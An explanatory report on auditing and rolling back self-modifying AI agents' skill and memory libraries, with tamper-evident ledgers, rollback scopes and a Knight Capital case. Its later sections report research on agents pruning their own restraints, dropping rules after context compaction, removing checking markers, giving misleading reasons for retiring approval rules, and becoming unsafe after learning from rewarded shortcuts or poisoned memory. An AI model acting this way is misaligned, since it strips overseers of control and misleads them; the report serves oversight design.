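| Test result | 60 Portuguese invoices: 31 right without the skill, 52 with it | The same 60: 55 right either way | 30 Portuguese credit notes: 13 right without the skill, 26 with it |
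| Approver | Office manager | Rule 3, version 2 | Office manager |
| Configuration before | 41 (hash a90c) | 57 (hash e5b8) | 63 (hash c46e) |
| Configuration after | 42 (hash 17d3) | 58 (hash 02fa) | 64 (hash 8b11) |

The content hashes match, so the office restored exactly the text it had approved in March. The base model had changed since then, so the March test result no longer applied and the office had to run a new test.

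The record also shows that the retirement went wrong because the test set contained 60 invoices and no credit notes. An investigator can search the ledger for other skills retired under rule 3 based on the same test set, and recheck them. The investigator can also use the parent field to find skills copied from a faulty one.

The approver field has to include the version of any automatic rule, because settings change. In Hermes, "archived for inactivity" once meant 90 idle days and now means 30. The record should also include rejected proposals, even though they don't change the configuration, because a skill that passed its test on the first attempt is more convincing than one that passed after twenty similar candidates had failed.

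A Hermes entry already has the actor, action, session and file hashes. The documented format does not include the base model, the test result, the approver or a hash of the whole configuration. Those four would be the most useful additions for the accounts office.

### Detecting changes to the ledger

A ledger is poor evidence if the agent can quietly edit it. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which every entry includes a hash that depends on the entry before it. In *aiAuthZ*, a system that controls which tools an agent may use, the hash of entry $k$ is essentially

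$$h_k=H(h_{k-1}\,\|\,k\,\|\,e_k),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $e_k$ is the content of the entry and the double bars join the pieces together. Suppose someone changes entry 58 so that the office manager appears to have approved the retirement. The stored hash no longer matches the content. Correcting it breaks the link to entry 59, and so on up to the latest entry.

A computer can recalculate all those hashes in well under a second, so the chain alone does not stop anyone who can rewrite the whole file. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore recommends copying the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. If a forger rewrites the chain, its latest hash will no longer match the copy. If the office copies the hash only once a day, someone could still rewrite entries added since the last copy. With only a few changes a day, the office can easily copy the hash after each one.

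Another protection is to calculate the hashes with a secret key that the agent does not have. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a chain with five kinds of tampering, including changed fields, deleted entries and reordered entries. The check caught all 500 attempts, 100 of each kind, on a log of ten entries. The tests did not include deleting only the newest entries, which would leave a shorter chain that still passes the check. Detecting that requires an outside copy of the latest entry number and hash.

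Both protections depend on who controls the storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if an operator controls both an append-only log and the system it monitors, an auditor still has to trust the operator. Hermes keeps its ledger in the same folder as the skills, and the documentation mentions no hash chain. An agent that can run commands under the user's account could probably edit the ledger. In the accounts office, only a separate service should have permission to write to the ledger and to the folder of active skills. The agent would submit each change to this service, which would log and install it.

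A permanent ledger may conflict with a duty to delete personal data, such as customer details in the evidence for a skill. *aiAuthZ* therefore encrypts the sensitive content separately and includes only its hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content but keeps the hash, so the chain still passes its check.

The law leaves most of these choices open. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic event logs throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, this requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for some uses and 2 August 2028 for certain products. Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering, according to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026).

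### Entries that were never written

A hash chain protects what is in the ledger, but it does not reveal what the writer left out or invented. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding assistant, and then made the program write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

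Omissions also happen without sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding program, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls at once and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found missing calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. They also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it.

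Comparing a record with a second one catches alterations more reliably than careful reading does. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, panels of three people spotted 37 per cent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the originals. The researchers then kept a separate log, outside the agent's program, of the commands it ran and the messages between it and the model. Comparing the records with this log exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

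The accounts office could keep a similar log of the skill texts that reach the model. If a text's hash were missing from the ledger, that would reveal an unlogged change. The storage service could also log every file it replaces, which would expose ledger entries for changes that never happened.

Zhao proves that an auditor needs such a second record to confirm any claim that every action followed a policy. Suppose the office says that a person approved every skill retirement in June. The ledger lists three retirements, all approved, but the agent could also have retired a fourth skill without approval and left it out. The ledger would be the same either way, so an auditor with no other record could not confirm the claim. Signing the ledger would not help, because the signature would be valid in both cases.

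Refuting the claim takes less evidence. One genuine retirement is enough if a complete approval log has no entry for it. If the office has lost the approval log for that day, Zhao would call the case undecidable, because the loss does not prove that nobody approved the retirement.

### Approvals and stated reasons

An approval also needs an independent record. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which an agent emails a document after its own chat window logs a confirmation from the user, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching record for that email. The confirmation shows only that the agent's interface recorded an event under the user's account.

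When a manager approves a skill, a system outside the agent's control should record the approval and the hash of the approved files. Without the hash, the agent could get approval for one version and install another. Even a perfect record cannot show that the manager read the skill or understood its effects.

Stated reasons are harder to verify. The entry for 8 June gives "redundant" as the reason for retiring portuguese-invoices. A well-protected ledger can prove that the proposer gave this reason at the time and that nobody changed it later. The office can also repeat the test to check whether the reason was true. But even a true reason may not be why a language model made the proposal. For example, an agent might propose retiring a skill because it forces the agent to stop and ask for approval, but describe the skill as redundant.

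The office can get some evidence of what drove the original proposal by replaying the decision in a sandbox with the same information, except for test results changed to show that the skill is clearly useful. If the agent still calls the skill redundant in most runs, the test results probably did not drive the proposal. If the agent changes its answer, that suggests the results mattered, though another motive could still have played a part.

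Anyone can reproduce a decision made by a fixed rule, such as retiring a skill after 30 idle days, by rerunning the code on the recorded dates. The office should therefore use fixed rules for routine retirements where it can. It should also store a language model's explanation separately from the evidence that the surrounding software collected.

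## Rollback: what can be restored and what cannot

Rollback means returning a component or a whole configuration to an earlier version. A good ledger lists the available versions, but the office still has to decide how much to undo. Suppose the accounts agent edits its read-invoice skill three times. On Monday it adds a check for duplicate invoices, on Tuesday it changes how the skill reads discounts, and on Wednesday it adds a new supplier's layout. On Friday, staff discover that Tuesday's edit was wrong.

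| Scope of rollback | What the office does | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One edit | Reverses Tuesday's change and keeps the other two | Only the faulty change, if the edits don't overlap |
| One component | Restores Monday's version of read-invoice | Wednesday's supplier layout as well |
| Whole configuration | Restores Monday's components, router, instructions, tools and base model | Every other change since Monday |

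Reversing one edit preserves the most work, but it produces a version of the skill that has never run. It makes sense when the office knows which edit caused the trouble. If the agent is making serious mistakes and nobody knows why, it is usually better to restore the whole configuration and investigate afterwards. This loses the most work but returns the office to a combination it has already tested. An automatic trigger like the robot study's detector does not solve this problem, because a falling score does not identify the edit responsible.

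### Keeping the work that came later

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file that someone else may have changed since. The simplest is to overwrite the file with a copy saved before the agent's edit. The second does the same, but only if nobody has changed the file since that edit. The third is a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to remove only the agent's changes.

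| Later change by someone else | Overwrite | Overwrite only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

All four test files gave these results. The files were simple and nobody edited them during the rollback, so a real office should expect messier cases. In a similar database test, the agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the undo command then deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compares the restored state with the original would pass. A rollback test therefore also has to check that later legitimate work has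 survived.

A merge combines text but does not check whether the result makes sense. If Wednesday's edit about a supplier's layout relies on Tuesday's edit about reading discounts, removing Tuesday's edit breaks Wednesday's, even though the two are in different paragraphs. Adapters are even harder to roll back, because each round of training builds on the one before. To undo the second of three rounds, the office has to restore the adapter saved after the first and repeat the third from there.

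### Effects outside the agent

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context and beliefs from the changes it has made in the world, because rollback affects them differently. Restoring an old version of draft-reminder changes the next letter but does not undo the effects of letters that customers have already read.

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever restores it must already have permission to write it back, without needing anyone else's help. Finally, no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. They sort an agent's actions into five classes, which for the accounts office might look like this:

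| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Reading an invoice |
| R1 | Exactly restorable | Editing a private draft after saving a copy |
| R2 | Correctable at a limited, known cost | Posting a ledger entry that a reversing entry can cancel |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Paying the wrong supplier, who has to agree to return the money |
| R4 | Irreversible | Emailing a customer's bank details to a stranger |

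By default, their software asks for approval before any action classed R2 or higher. They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can call, and labelled 115 as irreversible and only 31 as exactly restorable. These labels are drafts. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, agreed with 75, and rated most of the rest as harder to undo than labelled. Even a documented undo command may not restore everything. One command for the version-control program Git brought back every file but lost the record of an unfinished merge.

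When the effects of an action cannot be exactly reversed, the usual remedy is compensation, a further action that offsets the first, such as a refund. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs each action, pairs it with a declared compensating action, and runs the compensating actions in reverse order when a task fails. The order matters when, for example, the agent has opened a supplier account and then paid an invoice through it, because it has to recover the payment before it closes the account.

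*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation can itself fail. The survey also warns that restoring an agent's state can make it repeat actions it has already taken in the world. Suppose the agent pays an invoice on Tuesday, and the office then restores the agent to Monday's state. The invoice now looks unpaid, so the agent pays it again. A rollback can also bring back an approval that someone has since used or withdrawn. The record of payments and of used or withdrawn approvals therefore has to be kept outside the state that a rollback restores.

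After rolling back a skill, the office also has to check the invoices that the agent handled while the faulty version was active. Staff can find all of them using the configuration numbers in the task log.

### Memory stores in Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, has most of the parts needed to roll back a single component. Its agents keep what they learn in a memory store, a collection of text documents that they read and edit like files in a folder. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory creates a new version that later edits don't alter.

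Each version that an agent writes identifies the agent's session. Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for Ruby programmers, explains that these entries omit the API key (the credential) that started the session, so they establish "who made the write, not who is ultimately responsible". An investigator has to look up the responsible party separately.

The service has no restore command. To roll back a memory, the operator retrieves the old version and writes its content back, either as an update or, if the agent has deleted the memory, as a new memory. This adds another version to the history and leaves the faulty text there for investigators. Anthropic's *Versions de mémoire* lists only three kinds of change (created, modified and deleted), so a restoration looks like any other write. The office would have to record each restoration, and the reason for it, in its own ledger.

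An operator can also include in an update the hash of the text they last read. If someone has changed the memory since, the hashes differ and the store refuses the update. Waghmare and Sufi tested this "overwrite only if unchanged" rule, and the office should use it for every restoration.

To undo everything that one bad session wrote, the operator lists the store's versions, picks out those with that session's identifier, and writes back the version before each one. Any memory that another session has since edited needs manual review or a merge, because writing the old text back would erase the later edit.

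The service keeps each version for 30 days after it was written. It also keeps the recent versions of a live memory regardless of age, so a memory that seldom changes may have a longer history. This exception does not cover deleted memories. Suppose portuguese-invoices had been a memory in such a store, written on 3 March and deleted on 8 June. Its only version would have been 97 days old when the memory was deleted, and the documented rules would no longer have protected it. When the office wanted it back on 21 September, there might have been nothing to restore. Anthropic advises customers who need a longer history to export it.

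An operator can also archive a whole store, which makes it read-only and stops new sessions from using it. Archiving is permanent because the service has no command to reverse it. Deleting a store removes all its memories and versions. If the office may need a component again, moving its memory to an archive folder within a live store is safer. Anthropic's example of renaming a memory shows this kind of move. The memory stays live, so its recent versions remain available.

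### Consolidating memory into a separate store

Dreaming, Anthropic's offline review of an agent's notes, can change hundreds of memories at once. Rolling these back one by one would be miserable. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a design that avoids the problem by never editing the original:

1. The operator chooses an existing memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions.
2. The service copies the store and runs a model over the copy and the session transcripts.
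3. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new lessons, all in the copy.
4. The operator reviews the new store, then either attaches it to future sessions or discards it.

If the job fails or someone cancels it, the unfinished copy remains for inspection and the original is intact. An investigator can also read the dream's transcript to see what the model read and wrote. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported the feature's launch on 6 May, and Anthropic still calls it a research preview. Anthropic's announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), says customers can let dreaming update memory automatically or review the changes first.

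Undoing a dream only requires attaching the old store to new sessions again. Hermes Agent's snapshots can also restore the whole library, but Hermes changes the live library and keeps the copy as a backup. Dreaming leaves the live store unchanged until someone switches to the new one.

Undoing the switch gets harder with time, however. The agent writes new memories to the new store, so going back a month later means losing a month of lessons or copying them across by hand. An operator can't change the stores attached to a running session, so sessions already using the bad store have to end first. Anthropic also recommends archiving or deleting the original after switching over, but new sessions can't attach an archived store, and deleting it leaves no way to go back. The office should probably keep the original live until the new store has passed its tests and handled at least one month-end,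 even though storing both costs slightly more.

### Personal data in old versions

The office may have to erase any copy it keeps for rollback. If a customer asks it to delete their details and the agent has mentioned them in a memory, removing them from the memory's current text is not enough, because restoring last month's version would bring them back.

European law requires erasure "without undue delay" where the right to it applies, but it is unclear what that means for backups. The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) combines the findings of 32 data protection authorities, with answers from 764 organisations. Some organisations delete data from backups only when a newer backup overwrites the old one, for instance after a month. Others said they sometimes can't alter part of a backup because they must preserve it whole. The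 board says it may consider further guidance on the question. One of the better practices it found was replacing personal details with random characters, which keeps the structure of the backup intact.

Anthropic's memory stores offer redaction, which removes the content of an old version but leaves its entry in the history. Anthropic's *Redact a Memory Version* sets out what survives:

| Kept after redaction | Removed |
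|---|---|
| Identifiers of the version, memory and store | The text |
| Kind of change and its date | The memory's path (its name and folder) |
| Who wrote the version | The size of the text |
| Who redacted it, and when | The hash of the text |

Removing the hash is a sensible precaution, because if a memory contained only a four-digit code, anyone with the hash could try all 10,000 possibilities and find the one that matched. But without the hash, an auditor can no longer check whether the redacted text was the text that someone approved.

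A redacted version can't be restored. The service won't redact the current version of a live memory, so the operator has to replace or delete it first. Replacing it is usually better. The office can write a clean version that keeps the useful lesson ("confirm a change of bank details by telephone") without the customer's name, and then redact the older versions. This removes the personal data and still leaves a version to roll back to.

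Redacting a version in the store doesn't change copies elsewhere, so exported histories and full backups need separate treatment. The office could keep a list of erased items outside its backups, recording their identifiers but no personal details. After restoring any backup, it would erase the listed items again before letting the agent start work.

### When other components have learned from the faulty one

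Suppose the accounts agent writes a memory, A, which wrongly says that one supplier's prices exclude tax. The agent uses A to write a note, B, saying that this supplier undercharges, and a payment skill, C, which adds 23 per cent to the supplier's totals. Later it studies the payments that C produced and writes D, a rule for forecasting monthly spending. The office then finds the mistake and reverts A.

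| Component | Learned from | After the office reverts only A | What the office should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, a note on the supplier | A | The agent still thinks the supplier undercharges | Withdraw it, unless other evidence supports it |
| C, a payment skill | A | The agent still overpays by 23% | Withdraw it, rebuild it without A and test it |
| D, a forecasting rule | C | Forecasts are still too high | Rebuild it after C passes its test |

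The overpayments continue because C has its own copy of the instruction. The agent could even read B or C later and write A again.

The parent field in the ledger identifies the rest. A search for components with A as a parent finds B and C, and a search for components with B or C as a parent finds D. The office repeats this until a search finds nothing new. D never used A directly, so an investigator who stopped after the first search would miss it.

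Zhao and colleagues withdraw the whole group of affected items before repairing any of it. In their tests, repairing the items without withdrawing them took about half as long, but the agent could use every one of them until the repair was finished. A rebuilt item returns to use only if it passes its tests and everything it depends on has been repaired too. The tests have to be thorough, because checking only an item's format wrongly passed 88.6 per cent of stale items and testing only task performance passed 29.8 per cent, while the full set of checks passed none.

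The method depends heavily on complete provenance. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1 per cent of the links between items, 17.7 per cent of the affected items stayed in use, because one missing link hides everything beyond it. If an item is $L$ links away from the fault and each link is missing with probability $p$, the chance of failing to find it is

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $L=19$, the formula gives 17 per cent for $p=0.01$ and 62 per cent for $p=0.05$, close to the measured 17.7 and 61.8 per cent. Real provenance graphs have branches and shortcuts, so the formula is only a rough explanation. Still, it suggests that a library with short chains of learning is much easier to repair, which is a reason to have the agent learn from original invoices instead of its own earlier conclusions.

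Sometimes even a complete record doesn't help. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent imitates a planted skill and saves its copy under a new name, so a search by name would miss it. The survey also extends the search to files outside the agent, such as spreadsheets and support tickets, that people or other agents may now treat as fact. In the example, these include any budget based on D's forecasts.

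*memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways of cleaning a memory store after someone had planted false content in it. Deleting everything from an untrusted source worked best, scoring 0.64, while scanning for suspicious text scored 0.036, close to doing nothing. No automatic method could deal with a bad instruction inside an otherwise true and trusted memory, because deleting the memory also destroys the true part, so a person has to handle these cases.

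Adapters need a different kind of repair. Zhao and colleagues tested one that had learned from withdrawn material and measured how far each repair suppressed that material in the adapter's behaviour. Withdrawing the affected text raised suppression only from 8.7 to 12.5 per cent. Adjusting the adapter's weights raised it to 85.7 per cent, but 83.4 per cent of the agent's actions still used outdated information from the text that remained. Doing both gave 86.4 per cent suppression and no outdated actions. Retraining the adapter on the material that was still valid reached 91.8 per cent but took 8.4 times as much computing time as adjusting the weights.

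### Withdrawing too much

If B also rests on a letter in which the supplier admits undercharging, it should stay when A goes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, built a system that follows the links from a faulty memory, spares anything with independent support, and then repeats only the affected steps that led to the agent's answer. They compared it with other repairs on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support:

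| Repair | Cases with a corrected answer | Corrected cases that failed again | Sound memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model choose the repairs | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Follow the links and repeat selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
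| Follow the links and repeat nearly all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

Each repair was tested by asking the agent the last question again in a fresh session with the repaired memory. After the selective repair, more than a quarter of the corrected cases went wrong again. Repeating nearly every step reduced that to 7.1 per cent but took about four times as many model calls. The extra calls would be worthwhile for a skill that pays suppliers.

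The study is weaker evidence about descendants than it first appears. The system spared a derived memory if even one of its sources was unaffected, including when that source supported only part of the memory's content. As a result, it spared 141 of the 143 derived memories it considered and quarantined none. Nearly all the benefit to the memory store came from deleting the original faulty memories and redoing the steps that had produced them. The system also started with a list of the faulty memories, whereas an office may spend days finding A.

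Even these imperfect measurements are rare. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and none of the works reported how well recovery worked after corruption.

For each affected item, the office still has to decide what counts as a repair. *MemTX* (2026) offers a workable rule. It revokes false beliefs, quarantines summaries until it can rebuild them from sound sources, compensates for actions where possible, and logs the remaining actions as irreversible. In the example, the office should log the overpayments as irreversible if the supplier won't return the money.

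### Why an old version may no longer work

A restored component can match the original byte for byte and still fail, because the invoices, outside services, other skills or base model it was tested with may have changed.

Data that the newer version wrote can also cause trouble. Suppose update-ledger 2.0.0 starts storing amounts in cents, so that €120.00 becomes 12000. A week later the office goes back to version 1.2.0, which reads the same entry as €12,000. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes how software teams can avoid this by making the change in two releases. The first can read both formats but still writes the old one. Once it is running everywhere, the second starts writing the new format. The team can then go back from the second release to the first and still read all the data, but going back further is still unsafe.

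The accounts office could require the same two steps whenever the agent proposes a change to stored data. The agent can write both versions in a few minutes, but the office has to wait until the first is in use everywhere before installing the second.

Running old components on a new base model doesn't restore the old configuration. If configuration 41 used revision 2 of the model and the vendor now offers only revision 3, the office can't restore configuration 41. It can build a new configuration from the old components, but that configuration needs its own number and its own test.

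That test should include every check the office has added since it retired the old version. Version 1.3.0 of read-invoice passed the tests in place at the time, but the office added some of the later tests because 1.3.0 got something wrong. Restoring it brings those faults back. The office then has to choose between the old faults and the new one, and it can do so sensibly only if it has measured both. Practising a rollback in a sandbox beforehand is worthwhile because there may be no time for a full test in an emergency.

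### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One morning in 2012, its software made trades that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what happened in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

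The fault began with Power Peg, a function in Knight's order router, the program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where other code could still call it. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when a counter showed that it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg, which no longer had a way to stop.

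In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, but it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

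When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag still had its old meaning and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without limit. An internal system had already sent staff 97 emails that morning with the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Knight's staff then tried a rollback, removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked while the system was still trading. Power Peg was also still on those servers, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the fault spread to them. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

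The rollback failed because it restored only part of the configuration. It put the old code back on those seven servers while flagged orders were still arriving. The old code had been harmless as long as no order carried the flag, but nobody had tested it with flagged orders, and only the new code had been protecting the servers from them.

An agent's library could fail in the same way. Suppose the office retires a skill called pay-supplier but leaves it where other skills can call it, and the agent later gives a new skill the same name. If the office removes the new skill in an emergency, every call to pay-supplier may reach the old one. The software around the agent should block all calls to archived components and prevent the reuse of retired names. It should also let staff stop payments without changing any code. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system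 from the market, so its staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading.

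## Who may add, retire or restore a component

The software around an agent can block calls to archived components only as long as the agent cannot remove the block. Most components in a library help the agent do its work, but some, such as a rule that a second person must approve large payments, restrain it. An agent that may retire any component may also retire the ones that restrain it.

### Why a system might prune its own restraints

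The argument for limiting an agent's authority over its library has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system keeps or removes components according to a measured objective, such as the share of tasks it completes.
2. Some components exist to restrain the system, and they lower that measure.
3. A system with unrestricted authority to prune will therefore tend to remove them.

The argument does not assume that the agent is hostile to oversight. Suppose the accounts agent handles 1,000 payments a month, and its approval rule holds back 20 of them, one of which is fraudulent. If the score counts completed payments, retiring the rule raises it from 980 to 1,000. If the score also subtracts a penalty $w$ for each fraudulent payment, the rule survives only when

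$$980>1000-w,$$

so the penalty has to exceed 20 payments. If fraud occurs once in ten months, it has to exceed 200. An agent that tests the rule in a month without fraud sees only the cost, however large the penalty is.

### Do the premises hold?

Most of the systems described so far use a measured objective to choose which components to keep. Ratchet and SLIM retire skills by their scores, and *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design goal as maximising total utility, which typically means task performance. Hermes Agent's curator uses idle time instead, but a restraint that seldom applies can look idle too.

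Selecting for usefulness does not always make a library more dangerous. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for creating skills. Each agent worked through a mixture of harmful and ordinary tasks, kept only its skill library, and then attempted three harmless tasks in a new session. Learning helped the agent complete more ordinary tasks in 15 combinations and more harmful ones in 17. In 15 combinations, the agent also did harm in the new session without being asked to.

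When the researchers added controls that ranked and retired skills by usefulness alone, harm in the new session fell from 32 of 150 tasks to 12, and the share of useful work completed rose from 53 to 72 per cent. Usefulness was therefore a fair guide to removing bad skills.

In one study, the amount of useful work completed was a poor guide to which safeguards to keep. A system with strict safeguards retired skills that had a record of harm. Switching off this rule alone raised the completion of useful work from 41 to 61 per cent, while the number of tasks that caused harm rose only from 6 to 8 out of 150. But the system also loaded unsafe skills twice as often. An agent that chose its safeguards by how much work it completed would still switch the rule off.

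Stored refusals have a similar drawback. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that agents became safer when their memories included past refusals, but also refused more harmless requests.

The argument would hold with a weaker second premise. A restraint that leaves the score unchanged is also at risk of removal, because a rule like SLIM's retires anything that contributes almost nothing. The most direct test of this is Zhan, Ma and Haddadi's device-control experiment, in which such pruning removed the consent rules and forbidden actions rose about sevenfold.

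### Rules that disappear from a summary

Agents already prune their own working history through a step that developers call compaction. When a conversation grows too long, the model replaces it with a summary and continues from there. The summary is meant to keep what the current task needs, a standard similar to maximising a score, although the model is not maximising one.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether seven models would keep following a standing rule after their conversation was compacted into a summary. Each model received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of ordinary work, then a request that would break the rule. No model broke its rule with the full conversation in view, but after one compaction the models did so in 30 per cent of attempts. With one of the models, leaving the rule out of the summary led to violations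 60 per cent of the time, and putting it back reduced that to zero.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for local rules, such as company spending limits, and by 6 points for general safety rules that models tend to follow anyway. An office stores mostly local rules, because the model has no other way to learn them. However, Chen forced the summaries to be short, and the results ranged from no violations with one model to 59 per cent with two others.

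Agents also lose rules on much longer tasks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. The first compaction summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. More frequent compaction barely changed the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the scores alone would not have revealed the loss. The researchers had chosen programs on which cheating is less common, which may have made the missing rules look less important than they are.

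These experiments support the conclusion only indirectly, because omitting a rule from a summary is not the same as deciding to retire it. In the 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine study, an agent rewriting its own code actively removed markers used to check it.

### Restraints that stay in place but stop working

Adding components to a library can weaken a restraint without changing the restraint itself. Shao and colleagues studied agents that accumulate memories and tools, looking for "misevolution", their word for self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour.

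In one memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software faults and storing the strategies it had learned. The researchers then asked it to write malicious code, with and without those strategies in view:

| Condition | Requests refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before accumulating memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| After accumulating memory | 54.4% | 20.6% |
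| After, with a reminder that memories are only for reference | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The model's weights had not changed, and its experience came from ordinary repair work. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on web and household tasks. After GPT-4o had learned from harmless tasks, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 37 to 51 per cent on one benchmark. Adding the same amount of other text to its instructions gave 38 per cent, so the rise came from the content of the memories rather than the added length. This is probably because records of completed tasks encourage an agent to act and contain little about when to stop.

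Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of actions and feedback in which some shortcut had earned good ratings. In one, a person had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breaths. Across seven models, an average of 71.8 per cent of responses were unsafe, compared with none when the agents had no memory. This figure measures how readily models follow a misleading record. Because the researchers invented the histories, it doesn't measure how often real agents acquire such a record.

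In a longer simulation, the record built up naturally as a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests. The researchers gave the agent ten test questions every ten rounds. Its safety held steady, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This was one scenario with few test questions, so the exact timing means little, but a monthly check could easily have missed a change that one customer's rating set off.

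In a follow-up with newer models, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran the 40-case design on eleven of them. The average shares of unsafe responses were:

| Scenario | No memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

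GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0 to 100 per cent in customer service, and the warning made no difference there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any condition. Misevolution is therefore common but not inevitable, and an operator has to test for it again with each base model.

The tool experiments examined code that agents write or download. Shao and colleagues had agents build a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then gave them a similar task with a security trap. On average, 65.5 per cent of the second attempts were unsafe. Some were unsafe because the tool was faulty, and others because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Agents did even worse with public software projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The best model refused only 7.3 per cent of 371 such projects.

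Among the eleven newer models, unsafe reuse ranged from 24 to 56 per cent, and the models let through 82 to 95 per cent of the malicious projects. A security reminder cut the share let through from 86 to 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had no effect on Seed-OSS-36B.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite. They let agents built with the open-source program OpenClaw spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, and allowed them to rewrite their own core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried 30 attacks hidden in web pages. Each model fell for between one and six fewer attacks than before. About a third of the site's most popular posts discussed safety, which may explain the improvement. Self-modification seems to push an agent towards whatever its experience rewards or repeats, which can include caution.

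### When a restraint goes out of date

One objection to protecting restraints is that they become outdated like any other component. An approval limit of €500 may have made sense when the office was small, but ten years later half of all payments might exceed it, and staff would approve them without checking.

Protection should take the decision away from the agent, but it should not make the rule permanent. The agent can still gather evidence, such as how often the rule applied and how many of the held payments staff approved. A person then decides, using tests that include the requests the rule exists to block. A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If staff found nothing wrong with $n$ held payments, the true share of bad ones could still be as high as about

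$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at the 95 per cent confidence level. For 300 payments that is 1 per cent, which may be too much if the payments are large.

Each restraint should also have an owner and a review date. It should stay in force after that date until someone reviews it, because a restraint that lapses automatically can disappear through neglect. The owner needs to know how much legitimate work the restraint blocks, since it can be too strict, like the robot shield that blocked nearly every movement.

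### Ways to divide authority

An operator can limit an agent's authority in several ways, and they differ a good deal in how much evidence supports them:

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What it costs | Measured support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected components | Removal or rewriting of a restraint by the agent | Outdated rules stay until a person acts | Good for keeping rules in view |
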